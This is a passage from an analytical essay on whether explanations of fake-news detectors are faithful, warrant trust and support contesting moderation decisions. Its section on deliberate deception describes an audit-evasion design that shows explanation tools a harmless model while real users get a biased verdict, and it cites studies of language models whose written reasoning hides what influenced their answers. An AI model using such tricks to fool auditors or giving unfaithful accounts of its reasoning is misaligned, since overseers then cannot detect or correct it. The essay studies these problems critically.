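A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model sees only the cited words. Suppose the platform cites the alarmed words as its reason for flagging the hospital post. Comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.40 = 0.51, and sufficiency is 0.91 − 0.86 = 0.05. The alarmed words account for most of the score and nearly reproduce it on their own.

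So the explanation is faithful, and it exposes a bad reason, because whether people in the town are furious has no bearing on whether the hospital is closing. The editor needs to know this to object, and the operator needs to know it to repair the detector. The explanation is also embarrassing, so a platform has some motive to prefer one that is more plausible and less faithful.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that supported the correct answer. For methods that rank words, they removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table covers FEVER, which checks claims against Wikipedia passages, and a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. "Human match" measures agreement with the marked passages. Attention is a set of weights inside the network.

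| Source of the ranking | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency | Films: comprehensiveness | Films: sufficiency | Films: human match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human readers, while LIME was better at finding the words that the model depended on. Anyone who chose a method by how sensible its highlights looked would have picked the less faithful one. However, the test favours LIME, because LIME finds its words by deleting text and the test checks them the same way.

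Siwek and colleagues ran similar tests on fake-news detectors in 2026. They trained a convolutional and a recurrent network on the ISOT articles and used three methods to explain the networks' verdicts.

| Method | Convolutional: comprehensiveness | Convolutional: sufficiency | Recurrent: comprehensiveness | Recurrent: sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
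| LIME | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| SHAP | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

SHAP came last on the convolutional network and first on the recurrent one, so an operator can't assume the same method will suit every detector. The researchers conclude that all three methods capture the core of the decision comparably well. That seems to overstate the result for the recurrent network, where keeping only the cited words lowered the score by about half of the full scale. The researchers also don't compare the cited words with randomly chosen ones. Two figures for Integrated Gradients on the recurrent network are hard to reconcile. Removing the top words one at a time lowered the score by 0.44 on average over the steps, but removing them together lowered it by only 0.01. Unless the two measures covered different numbers of words, the score must have dropped sharply and then almost fully recovered as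 more words were removed.

Even perfect results would have had limited meaning here, because detectors trained on ISOT tend to recognise Reuters copy. A faithful explanation of such a detector would highlight Reuters' writing conventions.

### The trouble with deleting words

A newspaper would not print the headline "as county hospital shuts its doors for good". The detector learned from complete articles, so its score for one with words removed may partly reflect how unnatural the text has become. Some of the fall from 0.91 to 0.40 might have happened whichever words the platform had removed. Siwek and colleagues replaced words with the padding symbol that fills out short articles, and they warn that this can produce unnatural text and distort the behaviour of recurrent networks in particular. They advise using their figures only to compare methods.

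Removing the same number of random words is a partial control, because it damages the text to a similar degree. If that lowers the score only to 0.85, most of the fall to 0.40 is due to the particular words removed. A better test is to score a natural substitute, such as "Residents respond as county hospital shuts its doors for good". This is close to a counterfactual explanation. However, a person or another model has to write the substitute, and a rewrite usually changes more than one thing.

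Deletion can also miss a real cause. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a map of word shares assumes that words contribute independently. Suppose "shock" and "fury" are each enough to keep the score at 0.90. Removing either word then changes almost nothing, so testing one word at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing both reveals the effect, but someone has to think of testing that pair.

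For reasons like these, Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and type of input. Faithfulness can vary a lot. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which used tables of numbers rather than text, scored SHAP's faithfulness at 0.63 on house prices but 0.29 on wine quality. Shares assigned at random would score about 0.

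How well explanations reflect the model can also change when the operator retrains it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, retrained a transformer that predicts human-rights violations from court documents, adding a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its accuracy and fairness did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five repetitions. The same happened when they shuffled the word pairs behind the penalty so that it no longer related to stereotypes. An operator that has updated its detector since last testing its explanations would have to test them again, even if the error rate is the same.

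### Attention weights and internal components

A transformer's attention weights record how strongly each token draws on the others. They are convenient to use as an explanation because the model already calculates them, so nobody has to hide words to test their effect. Using them this way assumes that the words with the most attention mattered most.

DeYoung and colleagues give a likely reason why attention often fails to reflect what the model did. By the time the last layers assign attention, each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours. High attention on "hospital" could therefore reflect the word "fury" beside it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found attention alone notably weaker than SHAP in text classification.

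Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, studied both attention and the model's internal workings. Media bias concerns slanted wording rather than falsehood, but the classifiers are of the same kind. The study used 2,762 sentences from American news outlets. Trained annotators had judged half of them biased and marked the words responsible. The researchers trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, in base and large sizes, and tested how well three attention-based rankings picked out the marked words. AUC scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, where guessing gets 0.5, and weighting attention by its effect on the output worked best in every case. The task is hard because the annotators had marked fewer than two tokens per biased sentence on average.

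Chen and colleagues also trained each model to focus its attention on the experts' words. With plain last-layer attention, this training helped both RoBERTa models but made both BERT models worse. Even when it works, this training only makes the attention look more like a person's reasons.

The researchers looked for the attention heads that most affected the models' decisions. Attention heads are the units that compare words with one another. The researchers masked the words that the experts had marked, reran the masked sentence with one head's original values restored, and measured how far the prediction moved. They ranked the heads by this measure and restored the top 30 together. In the models with ordinary training, this recovered 57% of the original difference between biased and unbiased sentences in BERT base, 92% in BERT large, 29% in RoBERTa base and 7% in RoBERTa large.

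Unlike attention weights alone, this kind of evidence is causal. It still doesn't give an editor a usable reason, since "thirty heads in layers one to twelve" is no easier to dispute than a list of weights. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because the original difference in BERT large was only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment also measured a simple classifier that the researchers had attached to the network, not the network's own last step. They found no consistent link between how well a model's attention matched the experts and whether a few heads could reproduce its decisions, though with only eight configurations they could have missed one.

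### Extracted passages and retrieved evidence

Some systems partly answer this question by design, because they limit the classifier's input. One model selects a passage, called a rationale, and a second model classifies the article from that passage alone. If the first model selects only "county hospital shuts its doors for good", the editor can be sure that the classifier never received the words "shock and fury".

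DeYoung and colleagues consider such rationales inherently faithful, assuming the two models are independent. But this guarantee covers only the classifier, which sees nothing except the selected passage. The selector processes the whole post, and nobody knows why it chose that passage. If it responded to the post's alarmed tone by picking the most suspicious-looking sentence, the tone would influence the verdict even though the classifier never received the words that conveyed it.

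The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On FEVER, a selector and classifier both built on BERT reached an F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.870 for a related model that used the full text. On film reviews, the same design reached 0.860, compared with 0.970. A fact-check can often rest on a single sentence from Wikipedia, while a reviewer's opinion may be spread throughout the review.

A detector that looks up evidence can show the document it found. This has a large practical advantage over word shares, since the editor can read the document and judge for herself whether it contradicts her story. But the detector may have based its "false" verdict on the headline and only displayed the document alongside it. The platform can check by swapping the document for one that states the opposite and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the detector's stated reason is that it found no announcement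 of the closure, the platform can add the announcement and run the detector again.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model used as a detector can write an explanation for its verdict. The explanation is fluent, refers to the content of the post and needs no technical knowledge to read, so it is very plausible to readers.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) relays an argument for doubting that a language model's explanation of its verdict reflects how it reached that verdict. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the verdict, by predicting one word after another, and has no access to any record of how it reached the verdict.

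Researchers test such accounts by planting a hint in a question, for example a remark that the user favours one answer, and checking whether the model's account acknowledges the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. One language model rated 69.7% of the accounts faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and a second language model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints about the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models was stable across the two methods, so the results can be used to compare models but not to establish how faithful any one model's accounts are. None of the tests involved judging news, and different cues may influence a fake-news detector.

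*From Plausible to Actionable* objects to the tests as well. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single mismatch proves little, and asking for an explanation can itself make the answers worse. *FaithLens* (2025), a system for detecting claims that a source document doesn't support, found otherwise. Making ordinary language models explain themselves before answering had little or no effect on their scores. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to add explanations, but it also raises the possibility that the written reasoning contributed little to the answers. (Overall scores can stay the same while individual verdicts change, so it is only a hint.)

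In *From Fragments to Facts* (2025), a study of Hindi news, three language models produced explanations that often overemphasised unusual words and surface features of the text, or dealt with just one aspect of a story. The researchers had deliberately used a basic prompt to get weak examples for training, so these results aren't a fair measure of what the models can do.

One way to keep a language model's explanations faithful to a detector is to have the model describe only reasons that another method has calculated. In *Verifiable by construction*, Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues built a detector on named features such as sentiment, punctuation and the share of quoted text. SHAP finds the features that counted most, the system looks up the passages behind them, and the language model is instructed to describe only these. On articles checked by PolitiFact, removing three cited passages lowered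 the detector's confidence by 0.162, compared with 0.060 for random passages of the same length.

That supports a fair degree of faithfulness, but not the paper's claim to guarantee it "by design". The classifier that combines the features is itself opaque, SHAP only approximates it, and a language model can depart from its instructions. The numbers also need caution, because the paper reports 44% accuracy on a six-label version of LIAR, while its own chart of the individual verdicts works out at 71%.

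The platform could test the model's written reason for rejecting the hospital story. Suppose the model writes that no official source confirms the closure. If the verdict stays the same when the platform supplies the health authority's announcement, but changes when the platform tones down the headline, the stated reason was not the real one. Repeating each test several times would account for variation between runs.

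### How a biased model can pass inspection

So far the explanations have failed by accident. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a company can make them fail on purpose. LIME and SHAP question the model with altered inputs, and altered inputs look different from real ones. A company can train a second program to tell them apart and build a combined classifier:

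*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

where *f* is the biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. Real people get the biased verdict, while the explanation method mostly learns about *ψ*. It is the same arrangement as a platform that answers auditors with a cleaned-up detector, except that the trigger is the look of the input instead of who sent it.

The researchers tested this deception on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their biased model used only race and labelled every African-American defendant high-risk. Their harmless model used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature as most important for every held-out defendant, although the combined classifier still gave all of them the race-based verdict. SHAP did the same for 84% of them, but the version designed to fool SHAP reproduced the race-based verdict for only 91% of defendants.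 With two made-up features, the deception worked on SHAP in 67% of cases.

The attack fails if the company can't reliably recognise altered inputs. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps to use more than one method. The experiments covered only tabular data, but text would probably be no safer, because a sentence with missing words is easy to spot. Natural rewrites, which an ordinary newspaper might have published, would be much harder to recognise, which is another reason to prefer them to deletions.

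DeYoung and colleagues cite a finding that a model can easily learn to show deceptive attention weights. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. In 2026, Siwek and colleagues still listed deliberate manipulation among the risks and recommended treating explanations as aids to analysis, not as definitive evidence. Such manipulation matters for regulators and researchers who have query access and run their own explanation software. It matters less for a user who gets a notice from a platform, because the platform controls the wording of the notice and has no need to fool LIME.

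### Models that people can read

A model that people could read from the start would need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether that decision was explained correctly.

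A model that imitates another can make the same predictions from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to imitate COMPAS, then concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

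This is a strong objection to trusting explanations in bulk, but a weaker one when a single decision is in dispute. The editor only needs one explanation checked on one post, and the platform can do much of that with a handful of queries.

Rudin also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. According to her, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Text is different because a single word means little out of context, and neural networks brought gains by learning features that nobody had named.

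There is little evidence on how much performance a text classifier loses by being readable. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, every transformer had an F1 score above 0.80, while an earlier system based on hand-chosen linguistic features had 0.511. That is close to guessing on a two-way task, so the older system was a weak baseline. On ISOT, the readable model's F1 was less than one percentage point below the transformer's, and it held up far better when the subject changed. Shupta and colleagues' classifier, which uses named features but isn't itself readable, reached 73% accuracy on PolitiFact articles, compared with the 63% they quote for a convolutional network. Its accuracy was only 57% to 62% when they trained it on one kind of news and tested it on another.

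Rule-based detectors aim for explanations that people can read and that reflect what the model did. Besides the Tsetlin machine, these include *TELLER* (2024), which has a language model judge a set of statements about a post and then learns logical rules that combine the answers. In plain English, one learned rule is that a message is false when its background information is not accurate and objective. Anyone can read that rule, and an editor could dispute it. But Llama 2, an opaque language model, makes the difficult judgement of whether the information is accurate. The readable rules also come from a pruned copy of the system, from which the researchers removed minor weights as long as performance hardly fell. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim, and that advice applies here.

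*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. Applied to platforms, the rule would put the burden of proof on the party that has the data. Its effect would depend heavily on how "similar" is tested. The word-weight model would easily satisfy the rule on ISOT's ordinary held-out articles, even though it had learned to recognise the publisher.

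## Whether explanations make people trust detectors rightly

Suppose the platform sends the hospital story to a human reviewer with its score of 0.91 and an explanation. If the explanation highlights "shock" and "fury", the reviewer may notice that angry words don't make a story false, trust the detector less, and restore the post. If a language model instead writes that no official source confirms the closure, she may trust the detector more and uphold the demotion. The detector was wrong about this story, so the explanation that lowers her trust leads to the better decision.

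Trust in a detector is warranted if people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Relying on it when it is wrong is overtrust. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) separates trust, a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what a person does. Someone may accept a wrong verdict by mistake, or to avoid responsibility for the decision, without trusting the system much.

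Researchers often measure confidence, satisfaction or compliance instead of warranted trust. These resemble it, but all three can rise while people's judgements get worse. Confidence is how sure people feel of their own judgement, and satisfaction is how much they like the explanation. Compliance is doing what the detector recommends, which a reviewer with a quota to meet may do without believing in it.

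### Why more trust can mean more mistakes

On the hypothetical platform with a million posts, only 31% of the flagged posts were false. Suppose readers see 1,000 of those flags and at first accept half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. An attractive explanation then persuades them to accept 80% of each.

| What readers do | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
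| Accept a correct flag | 155 | 248 |
| Reject a correct flag | 155 | 62 |
| Accept a wrong flag | 345 | 552 |
| Reject a wrong flag | 345 | 138 |

Readers judge correctly when they accept a correct flag or reject a wrong one. They did so 500 times before the explanation and 386 times after, although a survey would have shown a large increase in trust.

Let *a* be the share of the detector's verdicts that are right, *p* the share of right verdicts that readers accept, and *q* the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. Then

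readers' accuracy = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If a detector is right in a share *a* of cases, and readers accept a share *p* of its right verdicts and *q* of its wrong ones, then an explanation that raises *p* and *q* by the same amount *d* changes readers' accuracy by (2*a* − 1)*d*. When the detector is right more than half the time, this indiscriminate increase in trust makes readers more accurate on average, but they catch fewer of the detector's mistakes. The gap *p* − *q* shows how well readers tell right verdicts from wrong ones. An experiment can measure this gap only if it counts responses to right and wrong verdicts separately.

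### Heatmaps that lowered trust

For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of 201. Participants had to pick 12 true stories to share from a queue in which half the stories were fake. One group had no assistance. The others could open a detector's verdict, either alone or with explanations: a heatmap of influential words, charts showing how much each related article and source had counted, or both. The detector combined four small models of a kind that predates large language models. The researchers arranged the queue so that one verdict in four was wrong.

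Of the stories people shared, 75% were true in the group shown every explanation and 68% in the group with no detector, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Explanations did not significantly improve on the detector's verdict alone.

The heatmaps had a clearer effect. People who saw only heatmaps agreed with the detector 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups. They also gave the lowest average estimate of its accuracy, 46%. When asked how the detector worked, 63.5% of them mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of people who saw only the verdict. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people how crude the detector's method was and kept them from overtrusting it.

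The figures don't show whether participants trusted the detector rightly, because the study doesn't report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts. A reader who accepted every right verdict and no wrong one would have agreed about 75% of the time, so a fall from 70% to 51% probably includes many rejections of correct verdicts. The measure also counts a verdict that the participant never opened as a lack of agreement. The heatmap group opened fewer verdicts than the group with every explanation, so some of the apparent distrust may have been loss of interest.

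The heatmap group also did not understand the detector well. When asked to predict its next verdicts, they were right 55% of the time, the worst result of any group. One participant reported feeling sure that they understood the detector, then predicting about a quarter of its verdicts correctly.

### Explanations that convince when they are wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did count the two kinds of verdict separately. They paid 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, a fourth saw GPT-3.5's explanations for both possible answers, and a fifth saw the passages and the single explanation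 together. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of claims that people judged correctly. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the gap *p* − *q* in percentage points. It shows how much more often people's answers matched the model's verdict when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. Some groups didn't see the verdict, so their answers matched it only incidentally.

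| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 | 10 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 87 | 35 | 22 |
| Explanations for both answers | 73 | 56 | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 | 30 |

People who read the explanation followed 87% of the model's right verdicts but also 65% of its wrong ones, so they did worse than chance on the claims the model got wrong. The explanations did help people somewhat to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, as the gap between the two rates grew from 10 points to 22, but the passages helped more. With 16 people in each group, these gaps are imprecise.

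Overall accuracy conceals this difference, at 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. The explanation was also much quicker, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Whether it is the better aid depends on how often the model is right. Compared with passages, it gained 8 points when the model was right and lost 19 when it was wrong, so it comes out ahead only if

0.08*a* > 0.19(1 − *a*)

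which means that *a* must be above about 70%. Compared with no help at all, the limit is 35%. The flags on the hypothetical platform, of which 31% are right, would fail both tests, although readers would presumably become more suspicious of a system that was wrong so often.

Explaining both sides reduced overtrust but lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when the model was right, because they had to work out which of two fluent arguments was sound. Adding the passages to a single explanation raised accuracy when the model was wrong from 35% to 43%, but the improvement was not significant.

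Of the people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 41% said they did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a true claim false and then listed facts that supported the claim. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they should also contradict themselves less often, so readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

### Fact-checks that did not help on average

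DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,159 people chosen to resemble the US population. Everyone saw 40 real-world political headlines, half of them false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-check, some saw one by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-check, and some saw one written by a person.

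ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three as true, four as false and 13 as "unsure". *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 52%, counting "unsure" as an error.

The researchers measured discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 4.5 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment shows no benefit but doesn't prove overall harm. The harm was clearer for particular headlines. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 points, though only two headlines fit this case.

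The hospital story could be treated the same way, because a model's training data doesn't cover the latest events, which DeVerna and colleagues call the "breaking news problem". Many current systems can search for those events, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a wrong or hesitant fact-check than of how often current models produce one.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but this doesn't show that people trust humans more than machines. Participants didn't know who had written the fact-checks, which began with a clear verdict and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. The researchers also collected the responses to human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the others.

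Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened them believed false headlines more often than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. That could be because people opened fact-checks of stories they already wanted to believe. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to open the fact-checks, so this comparison can't show whether opening them caused the difference.

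### What the explanation adds to the verdict

In both of these experiments, the explanation came with a verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts with and without explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them feedback from an AI system and let them revise their ratings. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong.

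A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief and the explanation lowered it further. The researchers call these explanations deceptive because they had instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer. A detector that mislabels a headline by mistake and then explains its label could produce much the same text.

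Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. This comparison was not in the study's preregistered analysis plan, and it may partly reflect what people believed at the start. Someone who already believes a true headline can move much further towards doubting it than towards believing it. The evidence that giving a reason increases a wrong label's influence is better than the evidence that wrong reasons are inherently more persuasive than right ones.

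People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected against wrong explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a wrong explanation. People were less inclined to believe a false headline if the stated reason didn't support the conclusion. The researchers chose the explanations for their quality, so weaker ones might persuade fewer people.

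### Studies with newer models

Warren and colleagues gave 208 paid participants eight claims each, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Everyone saw the model's certainty score and could open the two documents on which it had based its verdict. Some participants also saw a written justification, some an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and some neither. They had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

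In every condition, participants named the documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong. They also found the written explanations helpful, especially when the model was right or very certain. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This association doesn't show that reading the documents makes people more sceptical. The information people find useful also may not improve their decisions.

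The design probably encouraged people to consult the documents, since they were one click away on the same page. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants followed links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The question mattered too. In pilot sessions that asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to direct attention back to the AI.

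Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, analysed responses from 406 crowdworkers and journalists. Participants saw a truthfulness rating alone, with highlighted passages and a readability score, or with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, but the researchers presented them as the system's own to test what an ideal system might achieve. Both kinds of explanation made the system seem more useful and easier to understand. With written explanations, median accuracy was higher, but accuracy varied more from person to person. The paper describes the effect on accuracy as a contribution to better performance in one place and as no consistent improvement in another. It also does not report how often people followed wrong ratings, so it provides good evidence that people were satisfied with the explanations but weak evidence that their trust was warranted.

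Frontier models can gain people's trust while arguing for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for it or against it. People reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the theory. The study tested conversations, not explanations of a detector's verdict, and later corrections reversed the effect on belief. Still, a platform that judged its explanations by how much users said they trusted the AI could choose the misleading ones.

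### Trust in the moderation process

Unlike the people in these experiments, the newspaper's editor knows that the hospital is closing, so no explanation of the score will convince her that her story is false. She needs to decide whether to trust the process: whether the platform applies its rules consistently, and whether someone will correct the mistake.

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society. The participants agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. Explaining a score can make moderation more transparent, but accountability also requires someone who answers for the decision and can reverse it. Blackwell blames platforms' failures on underinvestment in safety, exploitative labour practices and the pressure to grow.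 Explanations would not change any of these. The workshops recorded what professionals value but didn't test what makes users trust a platform.

Blackwell also cites work by Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) to support the claim that platforms give users few opportunities for recourse. Even where users can appeal, how fair they find the process is a poor guide to whether its decisions are correct. A polite form might make the editor feel heard even if nobody rereads her story, and a user who rightly loses an appeal may still feel cheated. A study of appeals would have to measure how many mistakes they correct as well as how fair people find them.

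Human review protects the editor only if reviewers have time to disagree with the detector. According to Blackwell, a typical contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each. Participants in Si and colleagues' study took two and a half minutes to check a claim against passages, so a moderator with only seconds per item would have to rely on the detector's summary or her own first impression.

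### Whether trust should rest on explanations or on testing

People who think explanations build trust argue that nobody can evaluate a score without one. An explanation gives people something to check, and may reveal that a detector relies on keywords. People also want explanations. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, 20% of those who saw only the rating asked for more information about how the system had reached it, compared with 10% or fewer of those who saw explanations. The researchers warn, however, that explanations can encourage people to rely too much on the system, and recommend teaching users about its limits.

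The opposing view is that trust should come from tested reliability and independent oversight, because explanations mainly persuade. A single explanation can't show how often a detector is wrong, and people may defer to a reason without examining it. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier fact-checking research that found examples and word highlights did little to help people judge claims, but could lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice.

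A detector with a good average reliability can still make frequent mistakes about small newspapers. Error rates help a reviewer decide how much to trust the detector in general, but she needs evidence about the hospital to decide whether to trust it in this case.

The experiments give the sceptics good reason to distrust fluent justifications, but they don't show that explanations only persuade. Si and colleagues' explanations also made people somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and source passages did so without lowering people's accuracy on the claims the model got wrong. None of the experiments compared explanations with a published error rate or an independent audit, so they can't show which is the better basis for trust.

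Most participants were also paid volunteers who spent a short time judging other people's headlines and lost nothing if they were wrong. A professional reviewer might learn a detector's weak points over several months, or might stop reading its explanations altogether. Researchers also often fixed the proportion of wrong verdicts, at a quarter in Mohseni and colleagues' study and about half in Danry and colleagues'. People may respond differently to a system that is rarely wrong.

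Platforms could reduce overtrust by asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the detector's. Danry and colleagues report that such designs reduced overreliance in an experiment on food choices, though people found them more tiring. A platform could run a test in its review queue by adding flagged posts whose truth it had already checked, without telling reviewers which they were. It could show explanations for a random half of these posts, then count separately how many correct flags reviewers upheld and how many wrong ones they overturned.

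## What an explanation must show for a decision to be contested

To get the hospital story's demotion reversed, the newspaper's editor needs something she can dispute. An explanation can describe the model accurately without giving her that.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes that explanations can serve. Justification is about whether the model should be used at all, which here means whether the platform should demote posts with this detector. The platform has to make that case, and error rates and audits are relevant to it. Recourse is about a future decision, so the editor would learn what to change to get her next story through. Contestability is about a past decision, and they define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. "Revoked" here also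 covers a review, a correction or a rerun.

Advising the editor to write calmer headlines would be useful recourse, but it would treat the hospital story's demotion as correct and leave it in place. In Huang and Grote's account, recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong, and the organisation that made it may have little interest in finding out whether it was.

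Huang and Grote describe two standards for the information. It meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the triggering standard. They also assume that the decision is fully automated, which fits the hospital demotion. If a human reviewer had confirmed the score, the editor would also need to know how the reviewer used it.

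This notion of contestability is deliberately narrow. Huang and Grote contrast it with the view of Alfrink and colleagues (2023), who want people to be able to intervene in a system through a continuing relationship between those it affects and those who control it. On that wider view, the newspaper could also contest the 0.85 threshold, the choice of training labels and the policy of demoting posts before review. Huang and Grote would treat these as questions of justification, because judging a whole system takes different information from disputing one decision. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* also takes a wide view, in which a system explains its output progressively and assesses people's grounds for contesting it. Users seem to want a similar exchange, but with a person. Research cited in *AppealMod* (2023), a paper on handling user appeals, found that social media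 users ranked direct communication with human moderators among the top three ways to improve their ability to contest decisions.

The narrow notion is more useful for deciding what a platform should tell an author, but it does less to correct recurring faults. If the detector penalises alarmed headlines, the newspaper could win its appeal over the hospital story, then have to make the same appeal a month later over a story about a school.

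### What a counterfactual can establish

Huang and Grote test their account on counterfactual explanations. Software usually finds these by searching for a small change to the input that reverses the verdict. Given a post *x* that scored above the threshold, it looks for an altered version *x*′ that

minimises distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0.85

where *f* is the detector and the distance measures how much of the post has changed. For the hospital post, the platform might report that the score would have been below 0.85 with the headline "Residents respond as county hospital shuts its doors for good". The editor can understand this without any training, and the platform can produce it without looking inside the model.

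Both versions claim that the hospital is closing, so the detector must be wrong about one of them, but the comparison doesn't show which. If the hospital were staying open, the mistake would be letting the calm version through. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a general version of this limit. Even if similar cases deserve the same treatment, a counterfactual shows only that the model errs somewhere near a person's case, not that it erred in hers. They reach similar conclusions about LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a set of features sufficient to fix the verdict. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this too little to overturn a decision, since most models make errors somewhere.

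The counterfactual may still be enough to trigger a review. Suppose a calmer headline would have prevented the flags on 60% of the true posts that the hypothetical platform flagged, and on 40% of the false ones. That is 11,880 of the 19,800 true posts and 3,600 of the 9,000 false ones. Among these posts, 77% of the flags would be wrong, compared with 69% of all flags. The counterfactual therefore slightly strengthens the case for a review, but the author of a false story could use it too.

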